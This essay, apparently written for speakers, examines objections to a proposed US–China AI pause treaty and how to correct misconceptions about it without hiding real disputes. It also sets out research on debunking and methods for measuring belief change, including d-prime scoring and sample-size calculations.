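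With all these numbers, a country that knows its rival will race does better to race too, so someone can consistently support a treaty and oppose a unilateral pause. This doesn't hold for someone who is certain that any superintelligence would kill everyone, because they would gain nothing by winning the race, and pausing alone might buy some time. Another reader therefore has some reason to find it hard to believe that people who publish a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* oppose a unilateral pause. In the passage Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky rejects falling behind as a goal but doesn't say what his country should do if the others refuse.

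For a treaty to work, both governments also have to see that superintelligence is dangerous, so convincing only Americans is not enough. If China's leaders value racing alone at 5, they will race whatever the United States does, and the United States would then do better to race too.

### Objections to stopping together

Alexander's supporter admits that China may refuse to sign but thinks the offer is worth making, because China is behind in AI and so has more to gain from a halt. Xi Jinping has also expressed some concern about the risks, and informal discussions with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well. If China said no now, negotiators could still prepare a framework to use after an accident that frightened both governments.

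Readers used the first of these reasons to argue against a treaty. If China is behind, the United States has a lead to protect. China might also sign, use the pause to catch up in making chips, and be in a stronger position when it ended. The MIRI draft addresses part of this problem by monitoring chip factories and restricting research on better chips. Another reader replied that if China is catching up anyway, it has stronger reasons to agree today than it will in two years, which is an argument for starting talks soon.

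The United States may refuse too, so a speaker who presents China as the only obstacle misleads the audience. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "superintelligence" as his new name for AI in general, but he clearly wasn't offering to stop.

Either side may sign and then cheat. Treaties also have loopholes. One reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled that the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's air force but didn't mention rockets, so Germany developed rockets. He imagined China secretly training an AI on more than a billion smartphones, using 2% of each battery. Others answered that phone chips are badly suited to training and that the connections between phones are far too slow. More serious worries are that a country could hide a data center,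 or that both governments might want to cheat and therefore agree on weak inspections.

Inspections don't have to be perfect to change the game. Suppose racing alone would pay 5, but inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing again. Half the time the cheat gets 5, and half the time both countries race and it gets 1, so cheating pays 3 on average. The country that had paused gets 0 or 1, for an average of 1/2. Pausing is now better when:

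4p + ½(1 − p) > 3p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/3

Even someone with no fear of losing control could then have reason to pause, but only if a cheat would be caught in time. Whether inspectors could do that depends on chip tracking and intelligence work, which the algebra doesn't cover.

The Washington Free Beacon argues that an AI pause treaty would fail, citing the history of nuclear weapons. Five countries were recognized as nuclear powers when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired the bomb since. In its view, most American allies went without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and the treaty mattered much less. The count alone doesn't show whether the treaty worked, because nobody knows how many countries would have built a bomb without it. But the comparison is worrying for anyone who fears losing control of AI, since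 a single country that kept building could be enough to cause a disaster.

Readers also disagreed about what a treaty would achieve if both sides secretly broke it. One thought it would still be a huge win, because companies could no longer expect enormous profits from new models or improve them by testing them on the public. Others feared that safety research would suffer more than development, because researchers outside the secret programs would have only old models to study while governments built new ones for military use without oversight.

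The United States may not keep its word. One reader asked whether any American administration could be trusted to honor a pause, even one that Congress had approved. Another expected an intelligence or military agency to break it in secret, citing Edward Snowden's surveillance revelations. A third saw almost no chance that the American military would voluntarily accept Chinese inspectors. Alexander's supporter answers that the monitoring would be mutual, so China would have the same chance to catch cheating as the United States. That helps against secret programs, but it doesn't prevent a new president from openly leaving the treaty. The MIRI draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters, which would slow and discourage leaving if the country obeyed those rules on the way out.

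The race may also end before the two countries have learned to trust each other. Countries that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason not to cheat, because cheating loses them the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 and there is always a 50% chance of another round, so the average is two rounds. Two countries that keep pausing can expect 4 × 2 = 8 each. A country that cheats in the first round gets 5, but then both race and it can expect only 1 more, for a total of 6. Continuing to pause is therefore better than cheating, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

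But if one successful cheat wins the race for good, the other country can no longer punish the winner, which keeps getting 5 and can expect 10 in total. Critics who think superintelligence would give its owner permanent power are describing this situation, and their objection is strong for anyone who also expects the owner to stay in control of the superintelligence.

The reply is to start early, while neither country is close enough to superintelligence to win by cheating. Alexander's supporter suggests that the two governments first build the inspection system, then agree on a red line that would trigger the pause and on the safety measures that would let them end it. Each could see how honest the other was before either had to give up much. This would work only with enough time, and forecasts of how much time is left vary widely.

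A speaker who has two sentences to answer "If we pause, China will win" could say:

"This treaty would make China stop when we do, and inspectors would check both countries. Nobody knows whether either government would sign it and keep to it, or whether inspectors would catch cheating in time, so you can understand the plan and still doubt it would work."

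## Correcting a false belief without hiding a real dispute

Someone who says a pause would last forever may have misread a proposal, or may have read it carefully and concluded that governments would never lift the pause. A speaker who calls that prediction a myth is misleading the audience.

### A procedure for labeling beliefs

Before answering, a speaker can take four steps:

1. Quote the belief in the person's own words, and ask whether the quotation is fair.
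2. Name the proposal that the belief is about.
3. Check the proposal's text, including the exceptions.
4. Label the belief as false, true of some proposals, or disputed.

Some beliefs contain more than one claim, and each has to be judged separately. "A pause means spying on everyone" combines a claim about whom inspectors would monitor, which can be checked against the treaty text, with a forecast that the monitoring would spread. Sometimes the text doesn't cover the question, and then the speaker should say so instead of calling the belief false.

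Opponents can follow the same steps. Muhammad Amir, who studies international relations at Deakin University, does so in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He grants that few credible people want to freeze all AI permanently, and describes the serious proposal as a slowdown of the most capable systems that begins when they cross agreed risk thresholds. He then argues that it would fail because Washington wouldn't accept a freeze it couldn't confirm, Beijing wouldn't stop while American companies were ahead, and nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. Amir hasn't misread the proposal, so a supporter who disagrees with him has to argue about trust and inspections instead of explaining the text again.

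His description fits some proposals better than others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require strict oversight of developers above a compute threshold and let an international network of AI safety institutes order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. "Development could continue until someone finds a problem" is therefore true of that treaty but not of the MIRI draft, which would stop large training runs without waiting for such a judgment.

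### What would have to stop

The claim that "existing chatbots would be switched off" is false of Plan A. It is also false as a general statement about the MIRI draft, though owners would have to turn off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Scher and colleagues mention a further exception, in which members could, if stronger pressure were necessary, stop people in countries outside the agreement from using AI models over the internet. Those people could lose access to a chatbot that kept running for everyone else.

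People may have a good reason for expecting a shutdown. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Someone who remembers this may assume that every government restriction works the same way. It helps to explain that the order stopped people from using finished models, while the MIRI draft would mainly stop companies from training new ones.

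The belief that all AI would be banned is false for Plan A, the MIRI draft and PauseAI's proposal. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls Plan A "basically just an arms control deal", under which research on aligning and controlling AI would continue. The MIRI draft and PauseAI's proposal leave room for narrow AI.

A critic could still cite the MIRI draft's definition of AI, which seems to support the claim because it covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring thinking, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues admit that this may be too broad, and they don't want it to cover spellcheckers. But the definition doesn't ban anything by itself, because the bans come from later articles that limit training and research.

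Those limits could change. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten them immediately for 30 days, and the United States and China could then keep the tighter limits in place. A speaker can truthfully say that the draft would let people train small models without permission, but can't promise that training models of the same size would remain legal.

### Six months or forever

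The claim that the pause would last six months was true of the 2023 open letter but is false of the later proposals. The claim that it would last forever is harder to call true or false.

The MIRI draft has "unlimited duration", which means only that it has no expiry date. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles also had unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019. Under the MIRI draft, members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working. PauseAI would never lift its ban if alignment proved unsolvable, so a listener who says its pause might be permanent is right.

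Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, makes the strongest case that a supposedly temporary pause would become permanent. He accepts that some moratoriums end, such as the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, which scientists soon lifted. Others become bans, as with human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant.

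Barnett thinks an AI pause would probably follow the German pattern, because governments would demand proof of safety that nobody could give if AIs can hide their intentions. People who wanted to keep the pause for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs, would join those who feared AI. The longer the pause lasted, the more governments would fear a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

In Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, the policy writer Dean Ball asks who would decide that the conditions for ending a pause had been met, and what would happen if only one of the two countries thought so. The MIRI draft answers the second question. Its Executive Council can change the rules only by consensus, so either country could keep the limits in place unless the other left the agreement.

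This voting rule supports Barnett's fear, but his examples don't show how likely it is to come true. They include temporary and permanent moratoriums, and companies could make more money from ending an AI pause than from ending any of them. Barnett expects countries to be strongly tempted to break the pause. That temptation would also push governments to end it, unless they had built an enforcement system strong enough to resist the pressure. Some supporters also reply that a pause should last until someone can show that superintelligence is safe, so they would see a very long pause as the treaty working as intended.

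So "the text makes the pause permanent" is false of the MIRI draft, while "governments would never end it" is disputed.

### Surveillance and world government

None of the three proposals would replace national governments with a world government. Under the MIRI draft, each country would enforce the rules through its own agencies and could withdraw. But the claim that two governments would make the rules for everyone is close to the truth. The United States and China, as the council's first members, could amend the agreement without a vote by the other countries, which could only recommend changes.

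The claim about a surveillance state has a true part and a false part, which a correction should separate. The MIRI draft would monitor large groups of AI chips and some AI researchers, including where they work, so it is true that inspectors would watch some people. The claim that they would watch everyone is false, and the draft would not monitor ordinary laptops.

Barnett argues that a pause would become harder to enforce over time. He cites an estimate suggesting that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, the same amount as the MIRI draft's ceiling. That much computation cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has historically halved every two or three years, so even if a ban on making chips raised their cost by 1,000%, progress might undo the increase in about a decade. More efficient training methods would shorten that time. Governments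 would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers and suppress ideas that people can now publish freely.

Countries would also have a reason to let developers break the rules. Barnett compares such countries to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from undercutting the rest, and he expects the profits from AI to be far larger. He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state. To illustrate, he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers watch anyone whose behavior looks suspicious.

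Barnett doesn't accuse supporters of wanting this. He agrees that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen, but he doesn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough.

Ball expects trouble sooner if only the United States and China sign. He asks whether Washington would need capital controls to stop Americans from funding chip factories and AI laboratories in other countries, and whether it would have to take away the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers to stop them from leaving to work there. He points out that both measures are common in autocracies, and wonders whether the agreement would therefore have to include every country able to host large data centers.

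The MIRI draft aims for worldwide membership, so its answer to that last question is yes. Until then, its rules against funding forbidden research and selling chips to outsiders would cover some of what Ball has in mind. It doesn't call for taking away passports. If researchers moved to a country outside the agreement and restarted the work there, members would put pressure on that country, with force as a last resort. Ball's worry is therefore strongest for an agreement that leaves out most of the world, and for the early years of one that aims to include every country.

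To keep governments from abusing the treaty's powers, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal authority, shared control between countries and public reporting. They also argue that governments already inspect private businesses closely. Two federal inspectors work at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and American meat companies can't slaughter animals without inspectors present. But their main argument is that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny than the treaty does.

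The comparison with power plants is persuasive as long as dangerous training requires a large building full of expensive chips. It is weaker in the future Barnett describes, where a small group could do the same work cheaply. The draft restricts research to prevent that future, but such limits also restrict speech. PauseAI suggests that governments could ban the publication of dangerous algorithms as they ban illegal pornography. US courts have never clearly ruled on whether even the old law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment someone creates it is constitutional.

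Two questions therefore remain open: whether research limits can keep training expensive for decades, and whether governments would give the new powers back. A speaker who calls the fear of surveillance a misconception wrongly treats both as settled.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

The "compute overhang" objection from the 2023 debate is that a pause only stores up progress for later. Simple arithmetic shows how large the jump at the end of a pause could be.

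Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy in graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate it would double four times in a ten-year pause:

2^4 = 16

Training methods may matter even more. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, ten years would give:

3^10 ≈ 59,000

| What keeps improving during a ten-year pause | How much further the same training budget goes afterward |
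|---|---|
| Neither chips nor methods | No further |
| Chips only | 16 times |
| Methods only | About 59,000 times |
| Both | About 945,000 times |

The larger numbers are probably too high, because researchers who can't train large models would find fewer improvements. If methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year instead of three times, they would be about 58 times as efficient after ten years. But even a 16-fold gain would worry people who think safety depends on researchers studying each model before building a slightly stronger one.

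How well the overhang objection applies depends on the proposal. It fits the 2023 letter, which didn't include a halt to chip improvements, although little overhang would have built up in six months. But it is false to say that the MIRI draft does nothing about overhang. The draft would restrict research on both chips and training methods. It would also let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and for "modest expansion".

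People dispute whether it would do enough. The council could choose not to limit chip production, and secret research could continue. Governments could make a jump more gradual by raising the training ceiling in steps. If the ceiling tripled every year, going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would take about four years. Critics expect that in practice governments would end a pause hastily or during a political fight, and nothing in the text can rule that out.

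### Two mistakes that supporters make

Under the MIRI draft, the danger would not be over once the United States and China signed, though some supporters talk as if it would. MIRI lists reasons why the treaty might fail, including secret projects and countries that stay outside. After signing, governments would still have to locate the chips. The draft also leaves important details, such as a precise definition of an AI chip, to annexes that negotiators would still have to write.

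Signing a treaty also doesn't guarantee that a country will stay in it. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, a case Scher and colleagues cite themselves. They also imagine world leaders having to choose between two dangers: keeping the agreement when a secret project might build superintelligence anyway, or cancelling it and building superintelligence themselves.

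The MIRI draft contains no safety test for ending the pause, although other supporters say that governments would lift it once scientists had proved AI safe. Scher and colleagues call the details "open to debate" and suggest signs of readiness, such as a consensus among experts that alignment methods work and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power before lifting the pause. PauseAI requires democratic control as well, which a safety test could not prove.

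Ending the pause would therefore require a judgment based on incomplete evidence. Some supporters defend leaving the conditions for ending it vague, arguing that people deciding years from now will know much more about AI, so exact conditions written today would be worth little. That is a reasonable position, but supporters who hold it can't also promise clearly defined conditions for ending the pause.

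Some people on both sides also wrongly think the MIRI draft is meant to prevent superintelligence permanently. In MIRI's example of how events might unfold, the last stage is building superintelligence safely.

### What research on corrections has found

Psychologists and political scientists have tested corrections in many experiments, though the ones described here were not about AI treaties. The results can help with wording a correction, but they also suggest limits to what it can achieve.

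A correction works better if it replaces the false belief with another explanation. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers kept attributing the fire to the materials. They did so less when the correction also gave a different cause, such as arson.

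Nyhan and Reifler found the same pattern with a political story in *Displacing Misinformation about Events* (2015). Participants read about a fictional politician who resigned amid rumors of a bribery investigation. A denial backed by strong evidence reduced suspicion less than an innocent explanation for his resignation did. For a pause treaty, this means "No, it wouldn't ban chatbots" is a weak correction. "It would stop companies from training bigger models, but you could keep using today's if inspectors can check the chips" gives the listener something to believe instead.

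Studies since 2010 have rarely found that correcting people makes them believe the error more strongly, which researchers call a backfire effect. Many speakers worry about this, partly because of an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to think it had them. Wood and Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), and none of the corrections backfired. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the research in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), concluded that backfire is not a robust phenomenon, and called for more reliable measures and stronger designs.

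Corrections usually help. *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But a correction may not remove all of an error's influence. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined results from 6,527 people and found that, on average, a little remained.

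It may also help to answer the reasons people actually give. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe their theory and the evidence for it, and a chatbot then responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories are very different from a draft treaty, but the result fits the advice to begin by quoting the person.

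*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook, Ecker and colleagues, recommends starting with the fact, warning that a myth is coming, explaining why it is misleading, and then repeating the fact. But when Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared different orders in *Correction Format Has a Limited Role When Debunking Misinformation* (2021), they found that giving people the corrective information mattered far more than how it was arranged.

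People who accept a correction often keep their political opinions. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of misleading claims by Donald Trump (*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, 2020). Even Trump supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but the fact-checks had no measurable effect on what people thought of him.

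The same can happen with policies. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin ran seven survey experiments over 11 years for *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019). Americans who learned the real size of the immigrant population lowered their estimates, but their attitudes toward immigration hardly changed.

Correcting a false belief therefore may not change someone's position on a pause treaty. Opponents may still oppose it after learning that they could keep their chatbots, and supporters may still support it after learning that signing isn't enough. Most people have several reasons for their opinion, and a correction may remove only one. A correction has worked if someone understands the treaty better, even if they still oppose it.

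### Two model corrections

Suppose an opponent says, "This treaty would shut down ChatGPT and put everyone's computer under surveillance." A speaker explaining the MIRI draft could reply:

"The treaty would stop companies from training new AI models above a certain size. You could keep using today's ChatGPT as long as inspectors can check the chips it runs on. If they can't, the owner would have to turn those chips off. Inspectors would monitor some AI researchers and large groups of AI chips, which cost half a million dollars or more, but not your laptop. You may still be right to worry about where this leads, because if training a dangerous AI became very cheap, governments might want to watch much smaller computers. The treaty would restrict research to try to prevent that, but nobody knows whether this would work, and some people see restricting research as a threat to freedom in itself."

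The reply corrects two factual errors and replaces each with a description of what the treaty would do. It leaves the opponent's forecast alone.

A supporter might say, "Once America and China sign, we'll be safe until scientists prove that superintelligence can be controlled." The speaker could answer:

"After signing the treaty, governments would still have to find the chips, check how people use them, and bring in other countries. Someone could cheat, and a country could leave. There's also no agreed test that would prove superintelligence safe. One suggestion is to look for years of success in alignment research and a broad consensus that the methods work. America and China would then both have to agree to lift the limits, and they could disagree for a long time or lift them too quickly. You can think the treaty is worth all that, but telling people it would make them safe would be promising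 too much."

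## Deciding in advance how to measure a change in belief

An organizer who says a talk about a pause treaty "worked" may mean that people learned what the treaty says, became more worried about AI, came to support the treaty, or took action. A talk can achieve any of these without the others, so the organizer should decide which to measure before handing out a questionnaire. If the organizer instead measures ten unrelated things, each with the usual 5% risk of a fluke, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change by luck.

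### Knowledge, fear, support and action

| Outcome | A way to measure it | What a rise would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the treaty | True-or-false statements about the draft | That people like the treaty |
| Belief about the risk | "How likely is AI to cause human extinction this century?" | That people think a treaty would help |
| Support | "Should our country sign this draft?" | That people know what they would be signing |
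| Action | Counting who signs a petition or writes to a legislator | That people understand the treaty |

People can learn more about a treaty and support it less. A supporter who learns at a talk that the MIRI draft would allow attacks on data centers may stop supporting it. An organizer who measured only support would call the talk a failure, although it described the treaty accurately. More often, as in the immigration experiments by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, people learn the facts and keep their opinions.

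People who fear AI may want different things done about it. When the Existential Risk Observatory showed 500 Americans and Dutch people articles or videos about AI and extinction, awareness of the danger rose but support for military involvement in AI development did not. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience how likely an AI catastrophe was and whether preventing one should be a global priority, but they didn't ask about a treaty. Someone who left more worried might want a treaty, tougher rules for companies, or more money for alignment research.

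It is even harder to infer whether people will act. Nadel (2025), in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who tell pollsters they are concerned and the few who join a campaign. He proposed an experiment that would tell different groups about different AI harms and record who signed a petition or joined a campaigning group. Counting signatures is better than asking people whether they would sign, because people can say yes and never sign.

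No published study of communication about AI risk appears to have measured all four outcomes in the same people.

### Choosing a comparison

The cheapest design is a pre–post study, which surveys the same people before and after an event. Kestin and Soares used it in March 2026, when Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin questioned him on stage. About 180 people came. The first survey had 129 responses and the second had 113, but only 89 people's responses could be matched across both.

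Half the audience is therefore missing from the comparison, and people who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. Everyone had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, so the results may not apply to people who wouldn't have attended. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report more concern after the talk. The survey's anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

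A randomized comparison deals with some of these problems. The researcher assigns people by chance either to the talk or to a control group that does something unrelated, and gives both groups the same questionnaires. Anything people learn from the first questionnaire, or from a news story that week, should then affect both groups' answers about equally.

A study of *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, shows why a control group matters. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that players' scores for telling true news from fake rose from 0.86 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The control group, which played Tetris, improved from 0.84 to 0.86, so without it the researchers would have credited the game with the whole gain.

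A difference between the questions asked before and after can also be mistaken for a change in belief. In an Indian study, 1,002 people rated one set of headlines before playing *Bad News*, a game about how fake news works, and a different set afterward. They did better on the second set, but it may simply have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and had about half of them see the two sets in reverse order. They found no improvement, even among people who saw the headlines in the original order, so nobody knows for certain why the first study came out differently. Still, swapping the sets is easy and rules out one explanation. To do this when testing explanations of a treaty, researchers would write two questionnaires of similar difficulty and give each to half the people first.

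Testing a game requires a stricter comparison. If people who play a game about the MIRI draft learn more about it than people who play Tetris, that may be only because the Tetris players received no facts about it. To find out whether playing helps, the researcher has to give the control group a plain text that contains the same facts and takes about as long to read as the game takes to play.

*Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) reports a similar test with 282 people. Some practiced telling true headlines from fake ones with feedback, either as a game or as a plain exercise. Others played *Bad News* or did nothing. Afterward, the groups did not differ significantly in telling true from fake. Seabrooke and colleagues also suggest the reverse comparison, in which the control group gets the same material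 and game elements without the training. This would show whether the training helps, whereas a plain-text control shows whether the game format helps.

| Source of error | Pre–post study | Randomized, unrelated control | Randomized, plain text with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People guess the wanted answer | Serious | Serious, since only one group gets the message | Smaller, since both groups get it |
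| Volunteers already care | Results may not apply to others | Same | Same |
| People drop out | Those who stay may be those who liked it | Misleading if the two groups lose different people | Same, and likely if the game is tedious |
| People learn from the first questionnaire | Looks like an effect | Mostly cancels out | Mostly cancels out |
| The effect fades | Missed without a later test | Same | Same |

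No design removes every error, so the researcher has to deal with some separately. Someone other than the speaker can hand out the questionnaires and tell participants that honest answers are more useful than kind ones. The report can include everyone who started and state how many people left each group.

To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers have to test people again weeks later, but an immediate test can itself help people remember. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) cite two studies in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* suggesting that the effects of training people to spot misinformation can fade rapidly if they don't practice right afterward, for instance by answering test questions. A study that tests everyone immediately may therefore exaggerate how much an ordinary audience, which takes no test, would remember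 a month later. One solution is to give a random half of the participants only the later test.

Researchers have also tried refreshers. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes a five-minute version of *Bad News* for people who have already played it. If a treaty study uses refreshers like this, its results apply only to audiences who will also get them.

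### Scoring knowledge by discrimination

Suppose people accept 60% of the true statements about a treaty before a talk and 80% afterward. They may have learned something, or the talk may have made them more likely to agree with any statement about the treaty. The researcher can tell which only by also checking how often they accept false statements.

Psychologists call accepting a true statement a hit and accepting a false one a false alarm. A common measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), compares the two rates:

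d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.25 for 40%. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV calculates it.

Before the talk, people accept 60% of both kinds of statement:

d′ = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

If they accept 80% of both afterward, they agree more but have learned nothing:

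d′ = 0.84 − 0.84 = 0

If they accept 80% of the true statements and only 40% of the false ones, they have learned:

d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09

| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | d′ | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 0 | 50% |
| After, more agreement | 80% | 80% | 0 | 50% |
| After, more suspicion | 40% | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| After, learning | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 70% |

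People can score higher on a test of only true statements just by agreeing more often, and on a test of only false statements just by becoming more suspicious. For example, either learning or suspicion could raise the share of false statements they reject from 40% to 60%.

The eight-statement questionnaire on the MIRI draft has four true statements and four false ones, so it can be scored this way. "Don't know" counts as not accepting the statement, though the report should also say how many such answers there were. One person's score will be crude, since they can accept only 0 to 4 statements of each kind. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, a standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of statements accepted and 1 to the number asked, for each kind. A person with a perfect score then has rates of 4.5/5 = 90% for true statements and 0.5/5 = 10% for false ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56.

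People can also be biased for or against the treaty itself. After an enthusiastic talk, someone may accept every statement that makes the treaty sound good and reject the rest. To catch this, half of the true statements and half of the false ones should make the treaty sound good, and the others should make it sound bad.

Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other is simpler than calculating d′, but it can mislead. Suppose someone who accepts 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones becomes much stricter, and now accepts 31% and 6%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 25, as if the person had lost knowledge. But d′ is still about 1.1, so the person can tell true statements from false ones as well as before and only demands more evidence before accepting one.

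d′ has a weakness too. It assumes that people's impressions of true statements vary as much as their impressions of false ones. If they don't, d′ can change when people merely become stricter. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoid this assumption by using a rating scale, for example from 1 ("not at all reliable") to 7 ("very reliable"). They first count every rating of 7 as accepting the item, then every rating of 6 or 7, and so on. Each cutoff gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and together these form a curve on a graph. The area under the curve is the person's score, on the same scale as the *Go Viral!* results.

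### How many people to ask

A small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 40% of the control group supports signing the treaty, and the organizer hopes that a talk will raise support to 50%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it is real, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. These choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula:

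People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

If 30% of people drop out before the follow-up, the organizer has to recruit 385 ÷ 0.7 = 550 per group, or 1,100 in all. Smaller differences require far more people:

| Support in the two groups | Needed at the end, per group | Recruited, if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 | 136 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 550 |
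| 40% and 45% | 1,531 | 2,188 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 2,232 |

The last row shows why testing a game against a plain text requires many participants. If reading raises support to 50% and playing raises it to 55%, a study with 385 people per group would probably fail to detect the game's advantage.

Pre–post studies can use fewer people because they compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that 147 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting a fairly small change. But recruiting more people reduces only random error. If people answer to please the speaker, even a survey of 10,000 will still be biased.

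Large studies can also detect changes too small to matter. After 516 Swedish students played the game *Bad News*, their ability to tell misinformation from reliable content improved by 0.06 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but far below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. The organizer should decide beforehand what size of change would make the talk or game worthwhile.

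All these decisions belong in a preregistration, a dated public plan that states the main outcome, the number of participants, and the reasons for excluding anyone. Seabrooke and colleagues wrote one. They later replaced four participants whom survey software had flagged as likely bots. Their plan hadn't included this reason for exclusion, but they disclosed the change, which lets readers judge it.

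### Games against misinformation

Research on the game *Bad News* shows how much these choices matter. Players run a fake news site for about 15 minutes and learn six tricks, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed the game in the hope that practicing these tricks would work like a vaccine, helping people resist misinformation later. People have played it more than a million times.

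In 2019 the developers of the game *Bad News* reported that players trusted three fake news items less after playing, while their trust in two true ones barely changed. The study had no control group. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden added a control group that played Tetris in *Good News about Bad News* (2020), and found that *Bad News* players got better at spotting the tricks in 18 fake headlines. They also collected ratings of three true items but didn't report them.

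Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed this and other data in 2023 to see whether players had learned to tell true from fake or had become more suspicious of everything. In the 2020 study, players became clearly more suspicious, but their discrimination score rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, a difference small enough to be chance. Across eight groups of *Bad News* or *Go Viral!* players, seven became significantly more suspicious and three significantly better at telling true from fake.

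The exceptions are weak evidence for the games. One came from the 2019 study, which used widely reported events that many players would have recognized as its true items and fake items that the researchers had made up. Another was a rise from 0.89 to 0.90, and the third was the *Go Viral!* result that Tetris players nearly matched. But the title of the reanalysis overstates its results, because some groups had fewer than 100 players, too few to rule out a small gain.

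An independent experiment supported the critics. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of Canadian psychology students repeat the 2020 study with 353 participants in total and more true items. After the game, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, belief in true tweets fell by 0.51, and participants were no better at telling true tweets from false ones.

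The developers replied in 2024 as part of Leder's team. The critics had warned that overly general interventions could have devastating consequences, such as people losing trust in vaccines. Leder and colleagues call this warning "hyperbolic". They argue that someone who lowers a true headline's rating from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still trusts it, and that nobody has shown that a humorous game makes people disbelieve established facts. They also cite British research in which belief in fake news predicted lower COVID-19 vaccination, but belief in real news didn't predict vaccination.

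Their own data partly confirm the criticism. In *Harmony Square*, a similar game, players' ratings fell by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale for false items and by 0.36 for true ones. When the team added an exercise that told players which headlines they had judged correctly, ratings fell by 0.19 for false items and rose by 0.77 for true ones.

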